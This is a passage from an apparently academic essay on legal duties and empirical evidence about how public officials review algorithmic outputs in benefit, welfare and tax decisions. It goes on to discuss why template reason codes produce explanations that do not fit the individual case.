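An invented example shows the value of such an inquiry. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests for a benefit advance are fraudulent, and the requests a model flags are three times as likely as average to be fraudulent. Then 15 of every 100 flagged requests are fraudulent and 85 are honest. An official who knows only that the model is "three times better than chance" might think it safe to refuse a flagged request. If she knew that 85 of every 100 were honest, she would ask for evidence first. She cannot work out that figure from one file, so the authority has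 to test the model and give her the result. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision-making* that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they are. The payroll figure in the back-pay claim is one such input.

The duty to inquire is weak because courts apply a lenient standard to it. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court left it mainly to the public authority to decide what to investigate and how thoroughly. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, a test known as the *Wednesbury* standard after a 1947 case. The missing information has to be so central that the decision is irrational without it, so it is not enough to show that further inquiry would have been sensible.

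Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the existing standard is sufficient. According to Huq, Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and that courts might examine the decision more closely where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt. The more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more important the system's reliability becomes, so failing to investigate it can be irrational under the current test. Huq can also cite *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal held that adequate information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

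Huq's reply is convincing when the score is almost the only ground for a refusal, but less so when an official gives it some weight alongside other evidence. Suppose the agency has tested its model on claimants in general, but never on people with irregular pay. A separate test would be cheap and sensible, but the agency could probably satisfy the *Wednesbury* standard without it. Craig's more searching review would let a court ask why the agency had not run the test when people depended on the money. Craig's doubt therefore seems justified for the many cases in which software influences an official's decision but does not determine it.

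Courts have been stricter where Parliament has imposed a more specific duty. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of facial recognition, the manufacturer would not disclose details needed to test its software for bias. The Court of Appeal understood the commercial reason but held that it did not enable the police to meet their equality duty, which they could not delegate. A claimant who suspected that a risk model used changes of address as a proxy for ethnicity might do better relying on the equality duty than on *Tameside*.

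### Delegation and fettering

Two older rules also limit how far an official may defer to software. Under one, only the person or body given a power by statute may exercise it, unless the law allows otherwise. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An official who refuses every advance with a score above the threshold defers to the software in much the same way.

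Legislation can remove this objection. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make British benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, so using the calculator in the back-pay claim is not unlawful delegation. The rule against delegation is more useful where no such statute exists, and it may also help where an authority says an official decided but the official only passed on the output. An Australian court went further in *Pintarich* (2018), holding that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion.

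The rule against fettering applies where the law gives the official a choice. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a government board gave investment grants but refused them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the board's policy because the board was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Software may likewise recommend a standard result, as long as the official is free to consider an argument for a different one.

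Back pay doesn't illustrate the rule against fettering discretion well, because whether it counts as this month's earnings is a question of law, not a matter for the official's discretion. Suppose instead that a claimant owes the agency 800 and the official may waive the debt if the claimant is ill. The software recommends recovering 50 a month, and any waiver needs a manager's consent. Requiring consent is lawful if the manager reads the medical evidence and is willing to agree. But if the agency has told managers to approve no more than two waivers in every hundred cases, a third ill claimant among those hundred will be refused whatever the evidence, and the agency has fettered its discretion.

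### Whether proper review costs too much

Authorities can object that nobody could review millions of decisions to this standard. A hypothetical agency that pays 5 million awards a month would need about 833,000 hours to review each one for ten minutes. If each official had 125 working hours a month for reviews, this task alone would require nearly 6,700 officials. Most of them would spend their time confirming amounts that were already right. Review before payment would also delay money that people need, which is a particularly strong argument against requiring it when a claim is to be paid in full.

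However, neither the GDPR nor the UK GDPR requires an official to consider every award. EU countries can authorise automated benefit decisions by statute with suitable safeguards, and the British rules permit most such decisions without special authorisation. A demanding definition of meaningful involvement stops an authority from avoiding the safeguards by having an official click a button. An agency that cannot properly review every award can automate its decisions, tell people that it has done so and provide a proper review to those who ask. If 2 per cent of claimants asked, and each review took half an hour, the invented agency would need 400 officials.

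That saving depends on people recognising that something is wrong. The back-pay claimant may not, and the 2 per cent figure may be low only because many others do not either. The agency could reduce this problem by choosing some awards for review before payment. Suppose it sent officials the one award in a hundred where earnings had risen sharply or the employer had labelled a payment as arrears. These awards would include the back-pay claim, and reviewing them for ten minutes each would take another 67 officials. The agency could also change the software to show claimants a question about such payments.

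The time a review takes is easier to justify when an authority is about to refuse or reduce a payment. Even a ten-minute review of every request behind the 1.4 million advances that DWP paid in 2024–25 would have taken about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for some 156 officials at 1,500 hours each. Reviewing only proposed refusals would take far less time. The department already runs large-scale Targeted Case Reviews, so it can organise human checks when it considers the money at stake worth the effort.

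## How officials come to accept or contest an output

Researchers have used experiments, recordings and administrative data to study whether officials give outputs the consideration the law expects. An official can respond to an output in four ways. Deference means following the output without weighing anything else, and it becomes automation bias when there are signs that the output is wrong. Selective adherence means following the output mainly when it agrees with what the official already believes, including stereotypes. The official may also disregard the output or combine it with their own judgement.

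Suppose a model flags a claim as possible fraud, but the claimant's bank statements look normal. An official who refuses the claim because of the flag is deferring to it. If the same official would have ignored the flag for a claimant with a different surname, that is selective adherence. An official who never looks at the flag is disregarding it. An official who asks the claimant about an unexplained payment before deciding is combining the flag with other evidence. These responses are hard to tell apart when the official and the software agree, because the decision is the same whether or not the official checked the claim carefully. Researchers therefore look for cases where the output conflicts with other information the official has.

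### Three Dutch experiments

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports a survey in which Dutch participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. About half read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone was told the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

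Two experiments tested whether people trust machines too readily, and found no clear sign that they follow a score more often when they think an algorithm produced it. Among 605 members of the public in February 2020, 11.5 per cent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. A month later, with 904 new participants, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. In both experiments about four in five people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

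The March experiment also tested for selective adherence. Some participants saw the lowest score next to the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and others saw it next to a typical Dutch name. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score against El Amrani and 8.6 per cent followed it against the teacher with the Dutch name.

This evidence is fairly thin. The gap amounts to about 14 people and is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted its direction in advance. Most of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, among whom the figures were 12.9 and 6.2 per cent. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, they were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. The experiment was too small to show that the two sources of advice differ in this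 way, but it gives little direct support for selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

In February 2021 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. Only 4.8 per cent followed the algorithm's score, while 8.6 per cent followed the consultants' score. Civil servants of Dutch descent were also less likely to follow a low score for El Amrani (5.0 per cent) than for a teacher with a Dutch name (8.3 per cent). The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over a scandal in which the tax authority, using an algorithm that took nationality into account, wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud.

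Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants wary of algorithms and of discrimination. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the distrust was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Professional training might also protect civil servants from prejudice, but other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Another possibility is that participants chose answers that made them look fair, especially because the survey panel had links to the government. Without results from civil servants before the scandal, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

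The lack of automation bias in these experiments doesn't show that officials check outputs well. The participants had the conflicting evidence in front of them, no queue of other cases and no manager to answer to. In a benefit office, the conflicting evidence may be a payslip nobody has asked for. The experiments also compare trust in algorithms with trust in consultants, and about one participant in ten followed a score that conflicted with the written evaluation, whether the score came from an algorithm or a consultant. It isn't clear that they were wrong, since they believed the score was 95 per cent accurate.

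### Officials at work

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers read reports of child abuse or neglect and chose which to investigate. A new tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The recordings cover 207 reports, some of which the county had randomly assigned to teams that could see the score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, and those with access to the score opened it only after reaching a first view.

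When the score matched the team's view, the team moved on without questioning it. Staff found scores in the middle of the range useless. When a score contradicted them, they usually discussed why the tool might be wrong and kept their decision. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical association between scores and decisions, and only two reports on which a high score changed the outcome. In one of these, a team had decided not to investigate a child's cuts. After seeing a score of 16, the team looked again at the evidence, which could not rule out abuse.

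Some of the teams' objections were sound. The tool used records of families' past contact with child welfare and public benefits but not the new report, so it could not take account of an injury a teacher had just described. Others were mistaken. Staff sometimes attributed a score to a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use.

Polish job centre staff also rarely changed the outcome, but they started from the software's answer. Every public job centre had to use a profiling system between 2014 and 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, says the system scored each piece of data from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign people a profile, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that clerks overrode the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks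 lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

However, that figure understates the clerks' influence on the result. They conducted the interviews and had to fit open-ended answers into preset options, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes. A clerk could therefore affect the profile before the software calculated it, without recording an override.

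Officials report using more judgement than the Polish figure suggests. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline officials about algorithmic tools and found that they most often combined the output with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. But interviews are a weak test of deference, because few people would say they follow a machine without thinking. The Colorado caseworkers could truthfully have said they considered the scores, even though the scores hardly ever changed their decisions.

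### Overriding often and overriding well

These figures don't measure whether officials were right to accept or reject an output. Suppose software recommends granting or refusing each of 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. The table compares two hypothetical officials who review all 1,000.

| Reviewer | Outputs changed | Errors corrected | New errors made | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
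| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Official who overrides often | 100 | 10 | 90 | 130 |
| Official who overrides rarely | 20 | 18 | 2 | 34 |

The official who overrides five times as often leaves nearly four times as many errors. An authority that counted only overrides might conclude that this official was the more independent reviewer. Filling in the other columns requires knowing the right answers, which is especially hard for predictions, because once an authority has acted on one, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

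*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) estimates how caseworkers' decisions affect jobseekers at the Swedish public employment service. The service uses a model with 26 inputs to predict whether a jobseeker will find work unaided within six months. The software then recommends either searching alone or joining a support programme. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, and makes the decision. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so they are assigned to caseworkers more or less at random. If one caseworker's jobseekers do better than another's, the caseworkers' decisions are the likely reason.

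The service wants to help the people who most need support, but it also wants to increase total employment. These aims can conflict. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20 per cent chance of finding work alone and 25 per cent with a programme, while another has a 50 per cent chance alone and 70 per cent with a programme. If there is only one place, the first jobseeker needs it more. But giving it to the second produces more employment on average:

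- place for the first jobseeker: 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 expected jobs
- place for the second jobseeker: 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90 expected jobs

The model predicts only a person's chance of finding work without help. A caseworker who could tell how much each person would gain from a programme might therefore do better than the model.

On average, the caseworkers did worse on both aims. They deviated from the recommendation in 13.5 per cent of 130,705 decisions from 2022. To measure how well they judged need, Rambjer looked at employment among the people they left to search alone, since a better judge of need would choose people who are more likely to find work. Employment in this group was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been if the model had chosen the same share of people, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the model. To estimate the effect on total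 employment, Rambjer compared caseworkers who often deviated with those who seldom did. An average rate of deviation, compared with none, reduced the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimated effect after a year was smaller and not statistically significant.

These effects are small, and the estimates have limits. No caseworker left every jobseeker to search alone, so Rambjer had to extrapolate from the caseworkers who came closest. The data often record a decision only by whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months, so a delayed start can look like a deviation. Some training may also take longer than a year to help.

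The caseworkers also made access to programmes more equal. The software recommended programmes to 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than Rambjer's estimates of their job prospects justified. After the caseworkers' decisions, the shares were 15.3 and 12.7 per cent. But their deviations from the recommendations slightly reduced employment among the Swedish-born, so whether they improved on the software depends on how much weight the service gives to equal access.

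Other studies also find that officials' overrides can reduce or increase unfairness. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to replace a recommended bail decision with a harsher one when the defendant was Black. The evidence is also mixed on whether people are more likely to reject inaccurate outputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child welfare screeners were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But Sele and Chugunova found that people who monitored recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones.

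### What a non-specialist goes on

Officials without training in computing rely most usefully on facts that the software did not have. Swedish caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, and Rambjer compared these reasons with whether the jobseekers found full-time work within six months. If caseworkers had rejected recommendations at random, about 56 per cent of the jobseekers would have found such work. The rate was 23.5 percentage points higher than this when the recorded reason was that the person already had some work or would soon start a job, and 6.8 points higher when caseworkers simply judged that the person had good prospects. It was 32 points lower when caseworkers gave way because the jobseeker did not want the help.

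The caseworkers did best when they knew about a particular job, and they could get that information by asking. In the back-pay claim, the payslip would be just as useful to an official.

Officials also judge software by its record. In early laboratory experiments, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake discounted its later forecasts, even when it still did better than the human alternative. A good record can increase trust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that researchers have mainly documented automation bias in fields such as aviation, where people use reliable systems every day. They expect deference to grow in public offices if officials have similar experience. Benefit calculators are likely to produce such trust. If one award in 1,000 is wrong, an official who reviews 40 a day will get a wrong one about once every five weeks, and might miss it and conclude that the software is never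 wrong.

Colleagues can correct or spread misunderstandings about a tool. In the Colorado meetings, one person could usually explain what a score meant, but the teams often failed to notice that the tool did not use criminal records. If everyone on a team learned about the software from one another, their agreement is weak evidence that they understand it.

A heavy workload makes officials choose which errors to pursue. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model an official who can override only a limited number of recommendations. Suppose the official has one override for two cases, and in each case there is a 50 per cent chance that using it would help, with an average gain of 100 if it does. Saving the override for the second case is worth

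0.5 × 100 = 50.

The official should therefore use it on the first case only if the gain is more than 50, and would sensibly leave an error worth 40 uncorrected.

Data from homelessness services in St. Louis fit this model in one respect. Caseworkers were more likely to depart from the usual assignment to a type of housing when places in that type had recently become free. Pokharel and colleagues had to infer the usual rule from past decisions, so these caseworkers were not overriding software. The model also suits scarce housing better than benefits, because a claimant is entitled to the correct amount and an agency cannot justify an error of 40 by saying that staff were saving their time for a bigger one.

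Finally, officials consider who will take the blame. Paying a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent is harder to defend than refusing an honest one, because an official who refuses can point to the flag. The Polish clerks worried about their supervisors, and one Colorado team feared that a supervisor would reverse its decision because of the score. In Sweden, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to assign job search assistance when the software had recommended something else. Sztandar-Sztanderska, in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected conditions like these. The Polish case supports this view, because lack of time and fear of supervisors can produce a very low override rate even among officials who doubt the software.

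### Whether explanations, training or displayed uncertainty help

Explanations from the software may not help officials review its outputs better, since they often haven't helped people in experiments. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the system's suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people liked them less.

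The Colorado teams also decided before seeing the algorithm's output. That may have kept them from deferring to it, but it also gave them a decision to defend. An agency that adopted this order would need to check that its officials were still willing to change their minds.

The experiments on explanations apply only partly to tax and benefit work, because an official can compare an entry in a calculation with a document, whereas a reader can't look up a review's sentiment. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It applies written legal rules, which legal experts have checked, and the caseworker makes the final decision. An explanation of such an output could list each condition and the fact that met or failed it. A caseworker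 could check those facts much more easily than a chart of how 26 inputs contributed to a prediction. The experimental results are therefore a better guide to fraud scores than to benefit calculators.

The evidence on training is limited. Snow found that officials' understanding of a tool was one of five conditions that appeared to affect how they used it, along with whether they saw value in it and had opportunities to modify it. But after three hours of compulsory training, some of the Colorado staff still did not know which records the tool used or what the scores meant, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. General experience may not be enough either. The Swedish caseworkers who judged need better than the model had no more experience than those who did worse. A short test on what information the software does and does not have might be more useful than a longer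 course, since it would reveal misunderstandings like the one about criminal records.

Officials may ignore uncertainty even when a tool displays it. The Colorado screen showed, for each score, the percentage of children whom the authorities later removed from home. Even at the maximum score of 20, this was only 35 per cent. The percentages could have helped the teams interpret the middle scores that frustrated them, but Eiermann and colleagues found that the teams discussed only the scores. A statement such as "65 of 100 children with this score stayed at home" might have been harder to overlook than a percentage on a graph, though the study did not test this.

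Lee and colleagues studied uncertainty that reviewers could not see. At a selective American university, admissions officers read 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The two models placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Receiving the more favourable of the two scores did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chance of admission.

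The experiment's result is reassuring about admissions, but benefit officials may be easier to sway. The admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters and were used to weighing many qualities with no single correct ranking. An official who has two minutes to review a fraud flag has much less basis for questioning it. The experiment also did not test whether telling reviewers about the disagreement would improve their decisions.

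### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that such oversight often fails to provide meaningful control and may legitimise the outputs it should correct, as Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, reports. His argument runs roughly as follows:

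1. Many policies allow authorities to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The condition therefore does not remove the risks that made it necessary.
4. It still reassures the public, and it shifts responsibility for errors from the people who built and bought the system to the official who used it.
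5. Requiring oversight can therefore help authorities introduce flawed algorithms that they could not otherwise have justified.

Green would require authorities to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they introduce the algorithm. The public could then review and approve this justification and evidence.

One reply is that the second step is too general. The Swedish caseworkers did well when they knew about a job, and De-Arteaga's screeners caught some wrong scores. An authority could reasonably rely on officials to catch such errors. But the policies Green criticises often expect officials to guard against bias and unreliable models too, and correcting individual facts is not evidence that they can do that.

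Defenders of oversight can also argue that a flawed system would be worse without it, because the official may correct at least some errors and may be the only person a claimant can talk to. This is a good reason to keep officials involved, but it does not answer Green's objection that authorities treat the official's presence as a reason to trust the system. Green is not proposing that the software should decide alone. An agency that would not use a model without human review should find out whether the review catches the errors it is worried about.

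A more serious objection is that Green's test could delay useful software. In Sweden, the model did slightly better than the caseworkers on both of the service's aims. An agency that had to prove its oversight worked before using a model might keep making worse decisions in the meantime. The answer may be to allow limited trials, in which some officials see the output and others do not. Douglas County ran such a trial when it introduced its tool. A trial would give the agency the evidence Green asks for, but the agency would still have to decide what to do if the officials made the results worse.

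Green's argument is convincing when an authority cites human review as protection against a biased or inaccurate model. It is less convincing when officials review the facts of individual cases and have the documents and time to do so.

### Wrong facts and faults in the model

An official with no training in computing can catch an error if the case file or the claimant's answer to a question contains evidence of it. A payslip can show that earnings of 400 were back pay, and a letter from an employer can show that a jobseeker starts work on Monday. The official might also notice that the software has counted the same payment twice or used another person's record. To catch these errors, the official needs to know which data the software used, but not how it works otherwise.

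Faults in a statistical model may be visible only across many cases. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest claimants in general but 20 per cent of those who have recently moved house. An official who deals with 30 honest claimants who have moved in a year would see about six wrong flags, rather than the three expected at the normal rate. But even at the normal rate, about 7 officials in 100 would see six or more by chance. An official who receives only flagged claims also cannot tell how many people who had moved were not flagged. An agency with 30,000 honest claimants who had recently moved would find about 6,000 wrong flags instead of 3,000, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

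The Swedish system had faults that caseworkers could not have found from their own files. The service adjusted the model's cutoff according to how long a person had been unemployed, and Rambjer found that this made the software worse at identifying who would find work. Caseworkers saw only the final recommendation. The training data were also incomplete. When the service checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 per cent contained notes of a job or full-time study that its registers had missed. A caseworker might have noticed one missing job but could not have known how common the problem was or how it affected the predictions.

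Officials can sometimes reduce the effects of a fault without identifying it. The Swedish caseworkers narrowed the gap between immigrants and people born in Sweden, although the study does not show that they knew the software had exaggerated it. An authority cannot count on this, because officials who respond to their own impressions may just as easily widen a gap, as the Kentucky judges did.

A fault in a fixed-rule calculator, such as classifying back pay wrongly, can be easier to find. If the screen shows how the software classified the payment, an official who knows the benefit rules may recognise the fault from a single claim. But the official can correct only that claimant's award, and the software will repeat the mistake for others in the same situation. Dedyaev notes that an official could once soften a rule in an individual case, while a rule built into a system changes only when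 somebody redesigns it. If ten officials each correct one award, their corrections may look like ten unrelated slips. The agency needs to record why they changed the amounts, and somebody who can change the software needs to read those records.

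## Why officials send template explanations, and what machine-drafted reasons change

An official can check a claim carefully, reach a defensible result and still send a letter that does not explain it. In many tax and benefit offices, officials choose an entry from a menu, and software assembles the letter from template text.

### From the menu to the letter

Suppose an official reviews the back-pay claim and finds the payslip. She sees that the 400 was for work in January and February, looks up the rule, and concludes that back pay counts as earnings in the month the employer pays it. The award stays at 400. She may have misread the rule, but she has a reason the claimant could respond to.

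She has to enter a reason code to close the case. Somebody wrote the menu years ago for the most common results, and the nearest entry is "change in earnings". That code inserts a paragraph that the agency's lawyers approved for every award that changes with earnings. The software adds the claimant's name, the month and the new amount, but the template has no field for the months in which the person did the work or for the rule on back pay, so her conclusion about both stays in the case notes. The letter then goes out under the name of a manager who has seen at most the finished text, and who could not tell from it that the case depended on back pay.

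If officials explain decisions by choosing from 12 codes, each of which inserts a set paragraph, they can give only 12 explanations, however many different grounds they have. Authorities may also use the codes to count refusals by reason. An official in a hurry may therefore choose a code only with the statistics in mind, even though the claimant will read the paragraph it inserts as the reason for the decision.

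In a 2021 case in New Zealand, a refusal letter gave a different reason from the official's. A woman in Lower Hutt asked the Ministry of Social Development for NZ$20 for food because a vet bill had taken all her money. On the phone, an official refused because she had spent her last two grants on vet bills. The letter confirming the refusal gave the reason that food was "Not an essential need", according to Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential' after mistakenly telling beneficiary* (2021). The ministry replied that software had apparently generated the letter after somebody chose the wrong item from a drop-down menu. Its policy was never to classify food as "not essential".

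Almost five years later, a student in Christchurch received the same reason. She recalled the ministry telling her that she had used up her $100 monthly allowance, according to The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food 'not an essential need'* (2026). The ministry apologised and said it was reminding staff to select the correct reasons. Official documents showed that it had recorded "not an essential need" as the reason for more than 8,000 refusals of food grants in six years, and more often over time, according to 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026).

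The ministry describes this as an administrative error affecting 0.094 per cent of the more than 8.5 million applications it processed, but most of those applications were approved and needed no reason for refusal. It says it approves about 94 to 96 per cent of food grant applications each year, so it refused roughly 340,000 to 510,000 over the period. On those figures, the wrong code appeared in about one in every 40 to 65 refusals.

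The ministry also points out, fairly, that a wrong code does not make the underlying decision wrong. In both cases above, the person remembered hearing a different and more plausible reason. But someone who has only the letter would prepare to challenge a ground the official never relied on.

Reminding staff is a weak remedy, because the ministry had known about the problem since 2021. If the code can never be right for food, the software could leave it off the menu for food applications. That would not catch a wrong code that looks reasonable. In 2025 the ministry refused more than 18,000 food grants because the person could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances. 1News found this was the most common ground that year. Journalists found the other error because it was absurd, but hardly anyone would notice if an official chose this code by mistake.

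### Useful standard wording

Template text has real advantages. Lawyers can check it once, translators can prepare it in other languages, and two people in the same position receive the same account of the law. The German and Canadian courts discussed earlier accept standard paragraphs for these sorts of reasons. The trouble comes from wording that would fit any case. For the back-pay claim, it might read:

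> We have reviewed your award for March using the information we hold. Your award has changed because of a change in your earnings. We made this decision in line with the relevant regulations. Your award for March is 400.

Any claimant whose earnings had changed could receive this letter with a different month and amount. A better letter can also consist mostly of standard wording:

> Your employer paid you 400 on 14 March. Your payslip shows that this was back pay for January and February. Under regulation 12, we count back pay as earnings for the month in which you receive it. We deducted half of the 400 from your full award of 600, which leaves 400. If you think the payment belongs to January and February, you can ask us to reconsider.

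The regulation and the claim are both fictitious. The agency could use the sentence about the regulation in every letter on back pay, and the last sentence in most of them. To produce this letter, it would need a new code for back pay and fields for the payment date and the months of work. The claimant could then see which rule to dispute. If the law assigns back pay to the months of work, the letter gives a bad reason, but an adviser could quickly spot the mistake.

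One way to check whether a letter explains a person's result is to imagine sending it to someone else who got the same result. If everything in the letter would still be true, it hasn't explained the first person's result. The check applies to the whole letter rather than to each sentence, because a sentence that states a general rule should be true for everyone.

An official who has to search through 200 codes will probably choose the wrong one more often than an official with 12. But much of the detail does not need a code. The software already holds the payment date and the employer's name, so the official could confirm those and add only what she learned from the payslip.

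### Letters in four Danish authorities

Between October 2019 and December 2020, Roehl and Crompvoets studied how authorities in four areas of Danish administration produce such letters. They held interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with managers, specialists and caseworkers, collected 159 documents, and made 13 sets of observations, some of which involved following caseworkers for entire working days and looking over their shoulders.

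| Policy area | Authorities | Decisions a year | Interviews | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness benefits | Two municipalities | 40,000 | 21 | 7 |
| Return to work after long illness | One municipality | 120,000 | 9 | 2 |
| Farm subsidies | One national agency | 37,000 | 17 | 2 |
| Property valuation for tax | Two national agencies | 1,700,000 | 13 | 2 |

In all four areas, software either wrote the whole decision, including the reasons, or supplied a template that officials filled in with details. Roehl and Crompvoets found that this helped make the reasons formally complete and, to some extent, easier to understand. An official working from a template does not have to remember to cite the legal rules.

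Farmers had the opposite problem from the New Zealand applicants, because decisions on their subsidies often ran to 10 to 15 pages of detailed text and maps. Roehl and Crompvoets judged these incomprehensible to the average recipient. A farmer who lost money because one field did not contain the promised rye might have to find that field among all the others. The agency explained itself better before it decided. It monitored fields by satellite, and a phone app marked each one green, yellow or red according to whether it appeared to meet the conditions. A farmer who saw a red field could send in further evidence and correct a mistake before the agency sent its decision letter.

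The property valuation agencies had to explain a machine learning model that used more than 100 pieces of data about each property and compared it with 15 nearby properties. They designed a notice showing the most significant differences from the neighbouring properties, and put further details on a website. A head of department told Roehl and Crompvoets that the agency had tested more aggressive methods that could have given better valuations. It chose the less accurate model because it could explain that model's results to homeowners as "pluses and minuses".

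The study does not give the figures needed to judge whether that trade-off was worthwhile. Suppose the chosen model missed the true value by 10 per cent on average and the rejected one by 8 per cent. On a house worth 3 million kroner, choosing the model that was easier to explain would add 60,000 kroner to the average error. An owner who noticed that the agency had recorded 180 square metres instead of 140 might gain more than that. But owners who noticed nothing would get a less accurate valuation and no benefit, and comparing it with the neighbours' valuations would not show them that those were wrong too. The agencies were still introducing the system when Roehl and Crompvoets did their research, so the study cannot show whether owners understood the notices or used them to correct errors.

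Sometimes officials never wrote down the real explanation. One caseworker for the long-term unemployed often told her clients what an automatic message would mean before it arrived, because the messages tended to be "cold" and rigid. She thought some colleagues did the same, but they rarely discussed it with one another or with their manager. The New Zealand officials also gave a more sensible reason by phone than the one the software generated in writing. Such conversations help people, but a tribunal that later reads the file may find only the template.

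Managers in these authorities had little way of knowing whether letters made sense. Many thought the IT department was responsible for automated decisions, and Roehl and Crompvoets found no official document dividing responsibility for oversight between departments. One head of department in illness benefits found it hard to judge the quality of decisions that the software made alone, and wondered whether managers had to. All the managers could easily see how many cases came in and how many their staff completed. The farm subsidy agency displayed these numbers on whiteboards and discussed them at short daily meetings. A vague letter closes a case as well as a clear one, so officials judged by completed cases gain nothing from improving it.

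The authorities also differed in how they looked for errors. The property agencies' software compared every valuation with others in the same district before it became final, and officials reassessed the outliers. The two municipalities that paid illness benefits had not planned regular checks of finished decisions, and were surprised when journalists and the national ombudsman questioned whether the decisions were correct.

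They had reason to worry, because their software depended on codes that another authority controlled. The Danish tax authority supplied data on people's pay, with a code for each type of payment, and sometimes changed the codes without clear warning. Pay data could then arrive wrong or not at all, and lead to the wrong benefit. This could happen without any municipal official doing anything differently, and the template would have produced as smooth an explanation for the wrong figure as for the right one. The farm subsidy agency tried to manage such changes by putting lawyers, caseworkers and IT specialists in the same teams, which configured the software while the legal guidance was being written. The agency still struggled with the changes, but such a team could at least notice when a new rule required a new field in the letter.

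This is good evidence of how four authorities worked, though it comes mainly from their own staff. Roehl and Crompvoets did not interview the people who received the letters, so their findings on whether recipients could understand the letters are informed judgements.

### Refused visa applicants in Canada

People who receive vague refusals often try to work out the real reason together. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the Canadian immigration department's account of its software for sorting visitor visa applications with discussions among applicants on Reddit.

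The software is a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. It can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. The National Research Council, a government research body, reviewed the model and recommended experimenting with more complex types. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain, much as the Danish agency had done.

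This choice does not help refused applicants. The department does not tell officers which rules the software uses, so that the software's analysis will not influence them, and it publishes little of the documentation. More importantly, an officer makes the refusal, and the reasons for it are what the officer found, so even a perfect account of the model would not include them.

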